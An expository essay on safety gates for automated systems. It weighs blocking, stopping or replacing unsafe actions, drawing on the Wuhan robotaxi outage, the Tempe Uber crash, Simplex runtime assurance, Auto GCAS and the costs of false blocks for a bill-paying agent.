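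The way a car stops matters as well. Suppose two cars travel one behind the other at speed *u*. The front car brakes at a rate *b*, and the driver behind reacts after *t* seconds and brakes at a rate *a*. If the front car brakes at least as hard as the one behind, the rear driver avoids a collision only with a gap of at least

*ut* + *u*²/2*a* − *u*²/2*b*.

Two cars are travelling at 14 metres per second (about 50 km/h), and the rear driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be 25 metres to avoid a collision. If it brakes at only 3, about 7 metres is enough. A driver following one second behind, at 14 metres, would therefore avoid the front car if it braked gently but hit it if it braked hard.

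*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier simulation by several of the same researchers. In it, a remotely driven car loses its connection on a city street and brakes in a straight line while another car follows. The researchers varied the braking rate and the following driver's reaction time, and concluded that straight-line braking was an unsafe fallback under their assumptions.

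### Is a minimal risk condition safe?

Brettin and colleagues follow Stolte and colleagues in distinguishing the minimal risk condition from a safe state. They avoid the phrase "safe condition" because the meaning of "safe" depends on the audience and on what society will tolerate.

They also object to calling any automatic stop a minimal risk manoeuvre, the usual name for the movement that takes a car to its minimal risk condition. A car that brakes without checking its surroundings would end up in a good place only by luck. To minimise risk, it has to perceive its surroundings and work out which path is least dangerous. According to Brettin and colleagues, SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary, gives stopping in the lane as an example of "failure mitigation", which it distinguishes from reaching a minimal risk condition.

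The definition of "minimal risk condition" affects what engineers have to prove. If every minimal risk condition counts as a safe state, a company could argue that its car is safe because it always manages to stop. If the two terms are separate, the company also has to show that the risk is acceptable in the places where the car is likely to stop. Requiring a minimal risk condition to be safe also has some merit, because a regulator can then say that a car standing in a fast lane has not reached one and that the designers have more work to do. Both usages lead to the same result as long as someone examines the stopping place.

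### Stops that went wrong

Tandon and colleagues collected publicly documented incidents in which driverless cars obstructed traffic by stopping. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time, close together in the travel lanes of narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood, and could not move. The city's transport agency reported repeated unplanned stops that blocked buses, light rail and streetcars. During a storm in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as designed, but some partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

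The collection shows that stopping can cause harm, but not how often. It contains only reported incidents, with no count of the stops that prevented a crash or caused no trouble. Some entries also support stopping. The cars that drove through emergency scenes should have stopped earlier. Tandon and colleagues blame a sudden stop for worsening one pedestrian's injuries, but their summary of what appears to be the same case says that a driverless car dragged the pedestrian after a human driver's car had hit them, which means the driverless car was moving at the time.

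They mostly want to improve the doer, so that cars can recognise officials, understand spoken instructions and gestures, choose better places to pull over, and accept guidance from a remote operator.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

At about 8:57 on a Tuesday evening, people in Wuhan, China, began calling the traffic police about driverless taxis stopped in the road. The taxis belonged to Apollo Go, the ride-hailing service of the technology company Baidu. *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026) describes videos of the cars on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them.

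At least 100 cars had stopped, according to a traffic officer in a video cited by Reuters in The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. It isn't clear what share of the fleet this was, because reports differ on its size. A Hong Kong news report, 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026), puts the Wuhan fleet at about 400 cars, while Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts it at more than 1,000.

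For some passengers, the stop was only a nuisance. One told Chinese media that the taxi stopped just after turning a corner and that the screen showed a message saying staff would arrive in five minutes. After ten minutes, the passenger pressed the SOS button, reached customer service within seconds, then opened the door and walked away.

Other passengers were in much more danger. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* reports that some were afraid to get out because their taxis had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with vehicles passing on both sides. HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* relays the account of a Mr Lu, whose taxi stopped among fast-moving trucks on an elevated road. The SOS button didn't connect him to anyone, and calls from the rear screen kept dropping. After nearly two hours the taxi drove to the shoulder, but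 he was still afraid to get out because he had nowhere to walk. Police and an Apollo Go driver reached him at about 11 p.m.

Police said nobody was injured. But several drivers could not avoid the stationary taxis and hit them from behind, according to *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网.

The only official explanation so far is the preliminary police finding of a "system failure". On 2 April, a city transport official said the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported on 5 September that Apollo Go had still not disclosed the specific cause.

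Press reports offer three explanations, all unconfirmed. Industry insiders quoted by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, thought something unexpected had probably triggered the cars' safety self-checks, which then stopped the cars by design. The commentary on 凤凰网, which gives no source, says the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud servers, and that this set off a "minimal risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, a Taiwanese report citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, says a preliminary inquiry blamed Baidu engineers for stopping the moving cars where they were, without authorisation, to collect data.

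If a self-check or a lost connection stopped the cars, then a measure meant to protect people put them in danger. If engineers gave the order, the stop wasn't a safety response, and the system lacked a safeguard to keep stop commands from reaching cars in fast traffic. Under every explanation, the outage was dangerous on the ring road because the cars stopped where they were.

The Chinese authorities seem to have drawn a similar conclusion about lost connections. According to the 凤凰网 commentary, a draft mandatory standard completed in June requires an automated car to handle a communication failure using only its onboard systems. FintecDaily reported that when Apollo Go returned to parts of Wuhan in August, it kept to outlying districts with simpler roads.

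### Tempe, 18 March 2018

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows what can happen when designers worry too much about unnecessary stops. A Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was testing with Uber's own automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. An operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before impact from the car's data.

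| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the driving system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Reclassified her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
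| 1.5 | 43.8 | Saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Saw a bicycle fully in its path, recognised an emergency and began to suppress braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Ended the suppression, sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | Disengaged when the operator took the wheel |

Each time the system reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept failing to detect that she was walking steadily towards the car's lane. The design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times and operators had encountered such pedestrians.

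The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or a jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed. It then held back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the danger and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system braked if it could still prevent the collision within those limits. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, even if braking harder would have softened the impact.

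Uber's worry about false alarms was understandable. From September 2016 to March 2018, its self-driving test vehicles had 37 other crashes and incidents, and another vehicle rear-ended the test car in 25 of them. These figures help explain why engineers would be wary of sudden stops, though they aren't proof that the test cars had braked needlessly.

Removing the one-second delay alone would probably not have saved the woman. With jerk limited to 5 metres per second cubed, the brakes needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum force that the system allowed, and only 1.2 seconds remained. In that time they could have taken off about

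½ × 5 × 1.2² = 3.6 metres per second,

or 8 mph. The limits on braking and the long failure to predict her path mattered at least as much as the delay.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands, rather than because of false alarms. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system would have braked 1.4 seconds before impact and avoided her in 17 of them, and in the other three it would have cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. These results assume that the sensors worked perfectly, and the car was travelling at about the 43 mph limit of the system's pedestrian protection. The British centre Thatcham Research repeated the scenario with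 a dummy on a test track, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down considerably.

This weakens the argument that the doer's decision should prevail because it has more information. Uber's system had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and it detected the woman from about 350 feet away. The Volvo system had less information and would have recognised the danger only at 164 feet, but it would have used that information better.

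The NTSB blamed the operator as well as the braking design. It gave the probable cause as her failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television show. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber's design relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the company rarely checked the videos of its operators. About five months before the crash, it had also begun to test with one operator per car instead of two. In effect, Uber gave up other protection because it trusted operators whose reliability it had not measured. The NTSB adds that people are very poor at monitoring automation, and that the more reliable a system is, the less likely they are to notice when it fails.

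Uber later removed the delay, allowed the system to brake hard even if that would only soften a crash, raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed and worked with Volvo to keep the factory braking switched on. It reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing only at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop. Uber also simulated the crash with its improved software, which recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and stopped in time. That result supports improving the doer, whereas Volvo's simulation supports adding a separate guard, though each company was testing its own product.

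### What makes acting or stopping safer

The car in Tempe didn't brake when it needed to, and the cars in Wuhan stopped where they should have kept moving, at least to the shoulder. Neither acting nor stopping is a safe default in every setting. Which is safer depends largely on four features.

| Feature | Tempe | Wuhan ring road | Bill-paying agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The car approached a person at over 40 mph | Traffic approached the stopped cars | Nothing is moving |
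| Surroundings | A pedestrian stood in the car's path | Vehicles passed on both sides | The money stays in the account |
| Reversibility | A needless stop would probably have cost seconds, and the collision cost a life | A car could undo the stop only if it could still move | The company can pay late but may not recover a bad payment |
| Dependence of others | The pedestrian needed the car to brake | Passengers and other drivers needed the cars to clear the lane | The supplier is waiting for the money |

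The Wuhan passenger whose taxi stopped around a corner could walk away, but Mr Lu, in the same city on the same night, could not. A gate that checks only the car's internal faults cannot distinguish these situations.

Designers can also change some of these features in advance. Uber made hard braking much less drastic by cutting its test speed from 45 to 25 mph. At 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph and 9 from 25 mph. Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only in conditions where the car can carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself if the connection fails, using a system built solely for that purpose. Under such a rule, an operator whose cars could only stop in their lane would have to keep them off the ring road.

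## The case for replacing an unsafe action instead of stopping

The robotaxis on Wuhan's ring road needed a better command than "stop", such as "drive to the shoulder". Engineers who favor replacement think a gate that blocks an unsafe action should replace it with a safe one, and they argue that for some machines no other kind of gate works.

### Machines that cannot fall silent

Unlike a payment agent, a moving truck has no neutral state. If its steering receives no new command, the wheels may hold their last angle or return to the centre, depending on the design. An aircraft without commands keeps flying along a path that nobody has checked.

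*Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Wagner and colleagues, 2021), a Carnegie Mellon University patent, describes a difficulty with the usual doer and checker design. If the checker shuts down the whole function whenever the doer misbehaves, the system is fail-silent, but an aircraft has to keep flying even after its autonomous controller fails.

Commands also have to arrive on time. If a drone's software gets stuck in an endless loop, the gate has no unsafe command to reject and the drone drifts. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, de Niza, Andersson and Moreno add a small piece of verified code that runs just before each deadline. If no command has arrived, it sends a simple safe one, such as an order to hover.

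A test of this approach used a small drone that had to stay inside a virtual fence. A person with a game controller stood in for an unpredictable learning system. The gate checked each movement with an automated theorem prover, which sometimes took too long, so the gate did not respond in time. When that happened, the hover command kept the drone inside the fence.

### The Simplex architecture

Simplex is the best-known design for replacing commands. It has a main controller, a fallback controller simple enough for engineers to verify, and a switching rule that decides which of the two controls the machine.

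At each step, the main controller proposes a command *u*<sub>des</sub> in the current state *x*. The gate uses a model *F* of the machine to predict the next state, and then applies the rule

*u*<sub>act</sub> = *u*<sub>des</sub> if *F*(*x*, *u*<sub>des</sub>) is in *S*, and *u*<sub>b</sub> otherwise,

where *u*<sub>b</sub> is the fallback controller's command. *S* is the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine within its safety limits from then on. The machine must also stay in *S* for as long as the fallback controller is in charge.

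These conditions are enough to prove that a machine that starts in *S* stays in *S*, and so stays safe, whatever the main controller proposes. If the gate lets a command through, it has already checked that the next state is in *S*. If the gate replaces the command, the fallback controller keeps the machine in *S*. The proof relies on the model, the sensors and the fallback controller.

*S* also depends on what the fallback controller can do. A truck whose fallback can only brake in its lane has a smaller *S* than one whose fallback can also steer around an obstacle. A better fallback therefore gives the main controller more freedom.

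Engineers can sometimes calculate *S* in advance, but Hobbs and colleagues say this may be intractable for complex machines. The gate can instead simulate the fallback controller during operation and check that the simulated path avoids every hazard and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill for a truck, a circling pattern for an aircraft or a stable orbit for a spacecraft. The longer the simulated path, the more errors in the sensors or the model can distort it.

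### How early the gate must act

Suppose a truck is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at 4 metres per second squared. Its gate checks the situation every 0.5 seconds. To stop, the truck needs

*v*²/2*a* = 10²/(2 × 4) = 12.5 metres.

It also travels 10 × 0.5 = 5 metres between checks. The gate must therefore act while at least

*vT* + *v*²/2*a* = 5 + 12.5 = 17.5 metres

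remain, where *T* is the time between checks. If the gate measures 17 metres and lets the truck carry on, only 12 metres will remain at the next check. The truck will then hit the obstacle at 2 metres per second even with full braking. De Niza and colleagues use the same kind of sum for their drone, adding the distance it travels in one period to the distance it needs to reverse course.

Longer delays and weaker brakes force the gate to act earlier.

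| Case | Travel between checks (m) | Braking distance (m) | Gate must act by (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original truck | 5 | 12.5 | 17.5 |
| Checks every 1 second | 10 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Checks every 1 second and brakes at 2 m/s² | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Original truck at 20 m/s | 10 | 50 | 60 |

A half-second lag in the brakes would add 5 metres, the same as the slower checks. These figures also hold only if the truck doesn't speed up between checks. If the main controller could accelerate the original truck at 2 metres per second squared, the truck would need about 20.4 metres instead of 17.5.

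A longer margin can cause needless overrides, because at 35 metres the gate may override a good main controller that was about to brake anyway.

Switching to full braking is also abrupt. Hobbs and colleagues describe a smoother method, called active set invariance filtering, in which the gate picks the safe command closest to the one the main controller wanted. For the truck, let

*h* = 2*ad* − *v*²,

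where *d* is the distance to the obstacle. The truck can still stop as long as *h* is not negative. The filter limits how fast *h* may shrink, and allows slower shrinking as *h* approaches zero. If the allowed rate is α*h*, the truck's acceleration *u* must satisfy

*u* ≤ −*a* + α*h*/2*v*.

If α = 1 per second and there is no delay between checks, the original truck at 22.5 metres may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 17.5 metres it must brake at 2 metres per second squared, and at 12.5 metres it must brake fully.

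The filter intervenes more gently than a switch, but earlier. Raising α delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. The filter has to solve a small optimisation problem at every step, and Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a backup controller in case the filter finds no solution.

### Checking the fallback plan at run time

Engineers may not be able to build a fallback controller that they can verify. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) notes that no direct method exists for constructing one when a machine's behavior is nonlinear, as an aircraft's is. In the paper's design, the gate checks each fallback plan during operation, so engineers don't have to verify the controller that produces it.

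At each step, the main controller proposes one command, and the fallback controller adds further commands that should bring the machine to safety. The gate simulates the combined sequence. If the machine stays safe throughout and can remain safe afterwards, the gate stores the sequence and carries out the main controller's command. If the sequence fails the check, or the check takes too long, the gate carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier.

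Suppose the original truck is 22 metres from the obstacle, and the proposed plan is to hold speed for half a second and then brake. The plan needs 17.5 metres, so the gate accepts and stores it. Half a second later, 17 metres remain and the main controller again proposes holding speed. The new plan also needs 17.5 metres, so the gate rejects it and returns to the stored plan, whose next command is to brake. The truck stops 4.5 metres from the obstacle.

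Mehmood and colleagues prove that the machine stays safe however badly both controllers behave, provided that it starts with a safe plan, the model is accurate and the gate accepts only safe plans. A gate that rejected every new plan would meet these conditions, so they also prove a result about permissiveness. The main controller stays in charge throughout if its commands always leave a way to safety, the fallback controller always finds one, and the gate accepts every safe plan.

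In one simulated test of the design, 12 robots started on the edge of a circle and had to cross to the opposite side without coming within 1.7 units of each other. The gate rejected ten proposals, all the robots arrived, and the smallest separation was 1.724 units.

The other test used simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the centre of a circle at 807 feet per second. The fallback controller was a set of neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The researchers ran the networks alone and then with the gate, which required the aircraft to stay at least 1,500 feet apart.

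| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone (ft) | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex (ft) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 | 1,602 |
| 4 | 5,342 | 1,600 |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 |

With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the networks alone pushed the aircraft much further off their direct routes than the version with the gate, which let them pass closer together.

The aircraft results give little evidence of whether the gate could run fast enough in a real cockpit. The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time per aircraft on a laptop. If the laptop simulated 15 aircraft one after another, checking a 30-second plan would take about 8 seconds, but the controllers chose a new command every 2 seconds. Faster software or several processors would help. If the gate repeatedly failed to finish its checks in time, it would remain safe, but the aircraft would follow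 old plans for much of the flight.

The robots also did less well when Sheikhi and colleagues, in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, ran each test 20 times. With 12 robots, on average only about 8% reached their destinations or came close, and with 13 none did. Whenever the gate rejected a plan, it switched all the robots to the stored plan, which drove them out of the circle. The main controller then brought them back, the gate rejected the controller's next plan, and the cycle repeated.

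Sheikhi and colleagues therefore let the gate mix commands, switching robots to the stored plan one at a time until the combined plan was safe. The average success rate rose to 99% for 12 robots and 94% for 13, but was only 59% for 16.

### Two planners, each with a gate

The standard Simplex design has no run-time check on the fallback controller. Engineers therefore have to build it to a high standard and make it fail-operational. Koopman and colleagues avoid this in their patent by giving the vehicle two planners and a gate for each. The primary planner drives normally, and the secondary planner prepares a way to bring the vehicle to a safe stop. A selector then applies a fixed order of priority:

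- If the primary planner's gate has approved a plan, the selector uses it.
- If only the secondary planner's gate has approved one, the selector uses that.
- If neither gate has approved a plan, the selector orders a motion stop, which means braking and cutting the throttle, or opening a parachute on an aircraft.

Either planner can fail in any way, even maliciously, without making the vehicle unsafe. The gates need a high standard of engineering, but they can fail silent because the selector treats a missing plan like a rejected one. The selector must keep working when plans are missing, and its failure must trigger the motion stop.

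The secondary planner's gate also stores the last plan it approved and checks it again at every step. It gives the secondary planner a limited time to stop the vehicle. If the time runs out, the gate blocks the planner's output, and the selector orders the motion stop.

Koopman and colleagues want emergency plans to end with the vehicle stopped within the area its sensors cover. In their example, a vehicle swerves past a tree and returns to its original speed, but it may then be unable to stop for a boulder that was beyond its sensors' range when the manoeuvre began.

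Unreliable planners still reduce availability, because the vehicle will stop or switch to its secondary planner more often than its operator wants. And if both planners fail on the ring road, the last resort, a motion stop, still leaves the car standing in traffic.

### An automatic pull-up

Auto GCAS, the ground collision system on F-16 fighters, has replaced pilots' commands in service since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, his aircraft dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. A gate that could only block commands would not have helped, because the unconscious pilot could not give a safer command.

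Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, describes software that predicts collisions from navigation data, the aircraft's performance and a digital map of the terrain. At the last moment, the software commands the aircraft to roll its wings level and pull up at five times the force of gravity. Its switching rule resembles that of Simplex. It acts when the predicted recovery path meets the terrain plus a safety buffer, and it returns control once the aircraft will clear the ground.

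The developers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. The system must not activate during landings or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a manoeuvre, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that putting collision prevention last may seem odd, but say that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

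To decide when an automatic pull-up would be a nuisance, researchers needed to know when an alert pilot would act. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then rated the timing and their anxiety. The developers concluded from these flights that an automatic pull-up is not a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. An aircraft flying at 400 knots covers about 300 metres in that time.

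Castrejon (2023), in *AFRL researcher impacts community with runtime assurance*, credits the system with saving 13 lives and 12 aircraft. Lockheed Martin gives the same numbers and says over 600 F-16s carry it. Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), reports that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. AFRL helped develop the system, so this figure deserves more caution than the record of saves.

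The saves are good evidence that automatic replacement can work outside a simulator. But the figures don't include unnecessary pull-ups, so they don't measure the system's permissiveness. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) offers indirect evidence from the first year of a study of pilots. The pilots generally accepted the system and trusted it appropriately, though a display cue that anticipated the manoeuvre could change how they flew.

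Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a gate on a driverless car. It deals with one danger, the F-16 version uses one manoeuvre, and the space above an aircraft is usually empty. A car in heavy traffic may have no free space in any direction.

### What a monitor can enforce

Computer scientists have worked out how a gate's powers limit the rules it can enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider studied monitors that follow a program's steps and halt it before it breaks a rule. He showed that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules requiring that something bad never happens.

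Let *P* be the set of program runs that a rule accepts. The rule is a safety property if every run outside *P* has a finite beginning that no continuation can make acceptable. "Never pay an account that is not on the approved list" is a safety property because later payments cannot undo a forbidden one. "Pay every valid invoice eventually" is not a safety property, since an agent that has not yet paid an invoice could still pay it later. Halting the agent would only guarantee that some invoices stay unpaid.

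The monitor must also be able to prevent the bad event by halting. Halting a truck's software doesn't stop the truck, so this kind of monitor may be unable to enforce the safety property "never hit an obstacle".

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes monitors that can suppress actions and insert others. Suppose a company requires a matching ledger entry for every payment, and its agent always pays before writing the entry. If the monitor allows the payment and the agent then crashes, the payment has no entry. If the monitor halts the agent before it pays, no invoice ever gets paid. An editing monitor can hold the payment until the agent writes the entry, then release both together.

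Blocking an action until it can be checked works for a payment, which can wait, but not for a steering command. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) deals with systems that must respond at every step. A shield reads a system's inputs and outputs and immediately corrects any output that would lead to a violation of the safety rules. Software generates the shield from those rules, without a model of how the system works inside.

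The method treats the problem as a game between the shield and everything else. For the truck, the software would list possible combinations of position and speed and remove every one in which the truck has hit something. It would then remove any combination in which the surroundings could change in a way that leaves the shield with no safe response, and repeat this step until there is nothing more to remove. The remaining combinations form a finite version of the set *S* in Simplex, except that the shield can use any available command, not just those of one fallback controller.

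Bloem and colleagues also limit how long a shield may interfere. After an error, it may change the system's output for at most *k* steps in a row, and the software searches for the smallest *k* that works.

Sometimes no shield exists. If a pedestrian can step out 5 metres in front of a truck travelling at 10 metres per second, no command will stop it in time. The engineers then have to make the truck drive more slowly or assume that pedestrians won't do this, in which case their guarantee holds only as long as the assumption does.

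### When the replacement is wrong

A gate that replaces unsafe actions takes actions of its own, so it can cause accidents that a gate that only blocks could not. Hobbs and colleagues warn that if an F-16's navigation unit fails, Auto GCAS must not roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The system therefore monitors its inputs and stays inactive when they are unreliable.

A manoeuvre that avoids one danger may create another. An aircraft flying low could dive away from a second aircraft and hit the ground. Developers can combine protection against ground and mid-air collisions so that the software chooses a manoeuvre that avoids both, but Hobbs and colleagues say this greatly increases cost and development time. Separate protections are each easier to verify, but the part that chooses between them is harder. If that part deals with the most urgent danger first, the aircraft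 might avoid the ground by entering forbidden airspace.

Replacement helps only if the new action is less harmful than the old one. Let *q* be the share of interventions in which the original action would have caused an accident, and *r* the share in which the replacement causes one. If the accidents are equally serious, replacement reduces harm only when

*r* < *q*.

Suppose a gate intervenes 1,000 times and 1% of its replacement actions cause accidents. If 50 of the original actions would have caused accidents, the gate cuts accidents from 50 to 10, but if only 5 would have, it raises them from 5 to 10. A gate that raises many false alarms therefore needs much safer replacement actions.

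For the bill-paying agent, a block is often better than a replacement. If a supplier has changed banks and the gate replaces the unfamiliar account number with the one on file, the payment goes to the wrong account. The gate could instead ask a bookkeeper, or refuse the payment and tell the agent why.

The objection that a replacement action may itself be unsafe is a good reason to verify it, but it doesn't favor stopping a machine in traffic. Stopping also replaces the planned action, so engineers must verify it too, either by testing a simple manoeuvre in advance or by checking the action at run time. A run-time check requires less trust in the fallback controller but more in the model and the sensors.

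### Where the three views part

Whether to block an unsafe action or replace it depends first on whether the system is safe when stopped. If it is, as with many office agents, a checker that only blocks is easier to verify, and a fallback controller adds another source of error. If stopping leaves the system unsafe, prevention has to include a replacement action, even when prevention is treated as a separate duty.

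People also disagree about how much is lost when a safe action is wrongly blocked. Those who want the system left free to act expect the loss to be large. Replacing the action can reduce the loss because the machine keeps operating, but the robots that kept leaving their circle show that a safe replacement can still prevent the job from getting done.

The hardest disagreement is over whether engineers can specify and enforce gates across many systems. A truck's gate can calculate a safe distance from a stationary obstacle, but if the obstacle is another truck with its own gate, the distance depends on what that gate does. In the three-aircraft simulation, each aircraft checked separately for a collision with each of the others, and two still came within 175 feet. Mehmood and colleagues prevented this with one gate that checked all the aircraft's plans together. Independent operators may not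 want to share their plans or obey a common gate, so some researchers combine Simplex with contracts that specify what each system guarantees and what it assumes about the others.

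## When a block is worth its cost

Whether a gate should block a doubtful action depends on how likely the action is to be unsafe and on what each kind of mistake would cost. For a proposed action, let

- *q* be the probability that the action is unsafe,
- *H* be the harm if the gate lets an unsafe action through,
- *V* be the value lost if the gate blocks a safe action,
- *S* be the harm done by stopping, whether or not the action was safe.

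Allowing the action has an expected cost of *qH*, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*V* + *S*. The gate should therefore block when

*qH* > (1 − *q*)*V* + *S*,

which is the same as

*q* > (*V* + *S*)/(*H* + *V*).

Suppose the bill-paying agent proposes to pay an invoice for $99. The company loses the $99 if it pays a fraudulent invoice, and owes a $1 late fee if the gate blocks a genuine one. With *V* = 1, *H* = 99 and no other cost of stopping, the gate should block when the chance of fraud is above 1%. If every block also freezes the account until a bookkeeper investigates, which costs $10 in staff time, then *S* = 10 and the threshold rises to 11%.

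For a moving car, *S* includes the risk that another vehicle hits it after it stops. If *S* is as large as *H*, the threshold reaches 100%, and stopping is never worthwhile, however likely the action is to be unsafe. The gate then needs a replacement action with a smaller *S*, such as driving to the shoulder.

Designers can also reduce *V*, which depends on what happens after the block. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that receives a ranked list of actions from an agent and carries out the first safe one. The shield substitutes another action only if none on the list is safe. A false block then loses only the difference in value between the agent's first choice and its next safe one.

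Holding an action for review can be cheaper than either allowing or blocking it. Suppose *S* is zero and a check costs 50 cents and is always right. On average, allowing the $99 payment costs more than checking it if the chance of fraud is above about 0.5%, and blocking it costs more than checking it if the chance is below 50%. The company should therefore check every such payment whose chance of fraud is between those two figures.

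### Most blocks can be false

Most of a gate's blocks can be false even if it rarely blocks a safe action. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 1% are unsafe, and the gate blocks 95% of the unsafe actions and 2% of the safe ones. It then blocks 95 of the 100 unsafe actions and 198 of the 9,900 safe ones, so about two thirds of its 293 blocks are false.

The gate may still be worth having. An action it flags has a 95/293, or about 32%, chance of being unsafe, which is above both the 1% and 11% thresholds. At the prices in the invoice example, fraud would cost the company $9,900 without the gate. With the gate, the company loses $495 to the five missed frauds and $198 in late fees. If each block also takes $10 of staff time, the total with the gate is $3,623.

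If *p* is the share of actions that are unsafe, *m* the gate's miss rate and *f* the share of safe actions that it blocks, the chance that a blocked action is unsafe is

*p*(1 − *m*)/[*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

This chance falls quickly as the agent improves, even if the gate stays the same.

| Unsafe share of actions | Blocks per 10,000 actions | False blocks | Chance that a blocked action is unsafe |
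|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 293 | 198 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 209 | 200 | 4.5% |
| 0.01% | 201 | 200 | 0.5% |

When 0.1% of actions are unsafe, blocking is still worthwhile if stopping costs nothing, but not if it costs $10. At 0.01%, it is not worthwhile in either case. A company that replaces its agent with a more reliable one may therefore have to adjust a gate that used to work well. But removing the gate could be a mistake if some of the remaining errors are very harmful. If a bad payment cost $9,999 instead of $99, the threshold with *S* = 10 would be only 0.11%, and even the blocks in the last row would be worth their cost.

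### False blocks add up over a task

An agent often needs many actions to finish one task. If the gate wrongly blocks 2% of safe actions, and its errors are independent, the chance that a task of 40 safe actions escapes any false block is

0.98<sup>40</sup> ≈ 0.45.

More than half of such tasks have at least one false block. For 95% of them to have none, the gate could wrongly block at most about 0.13% of safe actions, or one in 780.

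The chance of an unsafe action also grows with the number of actions in a task. If 1% of an agent's actions are unsafe, about 33% of 40-action tasks would include at least one. A gate that misses 5% of unsafe actions would reduce the share of tasks in which one takes effect to about 2%.

A false block does not always end the task, because the agent may find another safe way to continue. If it recovers from 80% of false blocks, only 0.4% of its safe actions result in a false block that ends the task, and about 85% of tasks can finish. False blocks also tend to cluster. A gate that blocks payments to every foreign bank account may block some tasks repeatedly and never affect the others. More than 45% of tasks would then avoid false blocks, but the company might be unable to pay its foreign suppliers at all.

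### Voting between monitors

A gate can combine the outputs of several monitors. Suppose each monitor misses 5% of unsafe actions and flags 2% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. If either of two monitors can block an action, an unsafe action gets through only when both miss it, so the miss rate is 0.05², or 0.25%. But the gate blocks a safe action if either monitor flags it, which happens with probability 1 − 0.98², or 3.96%.

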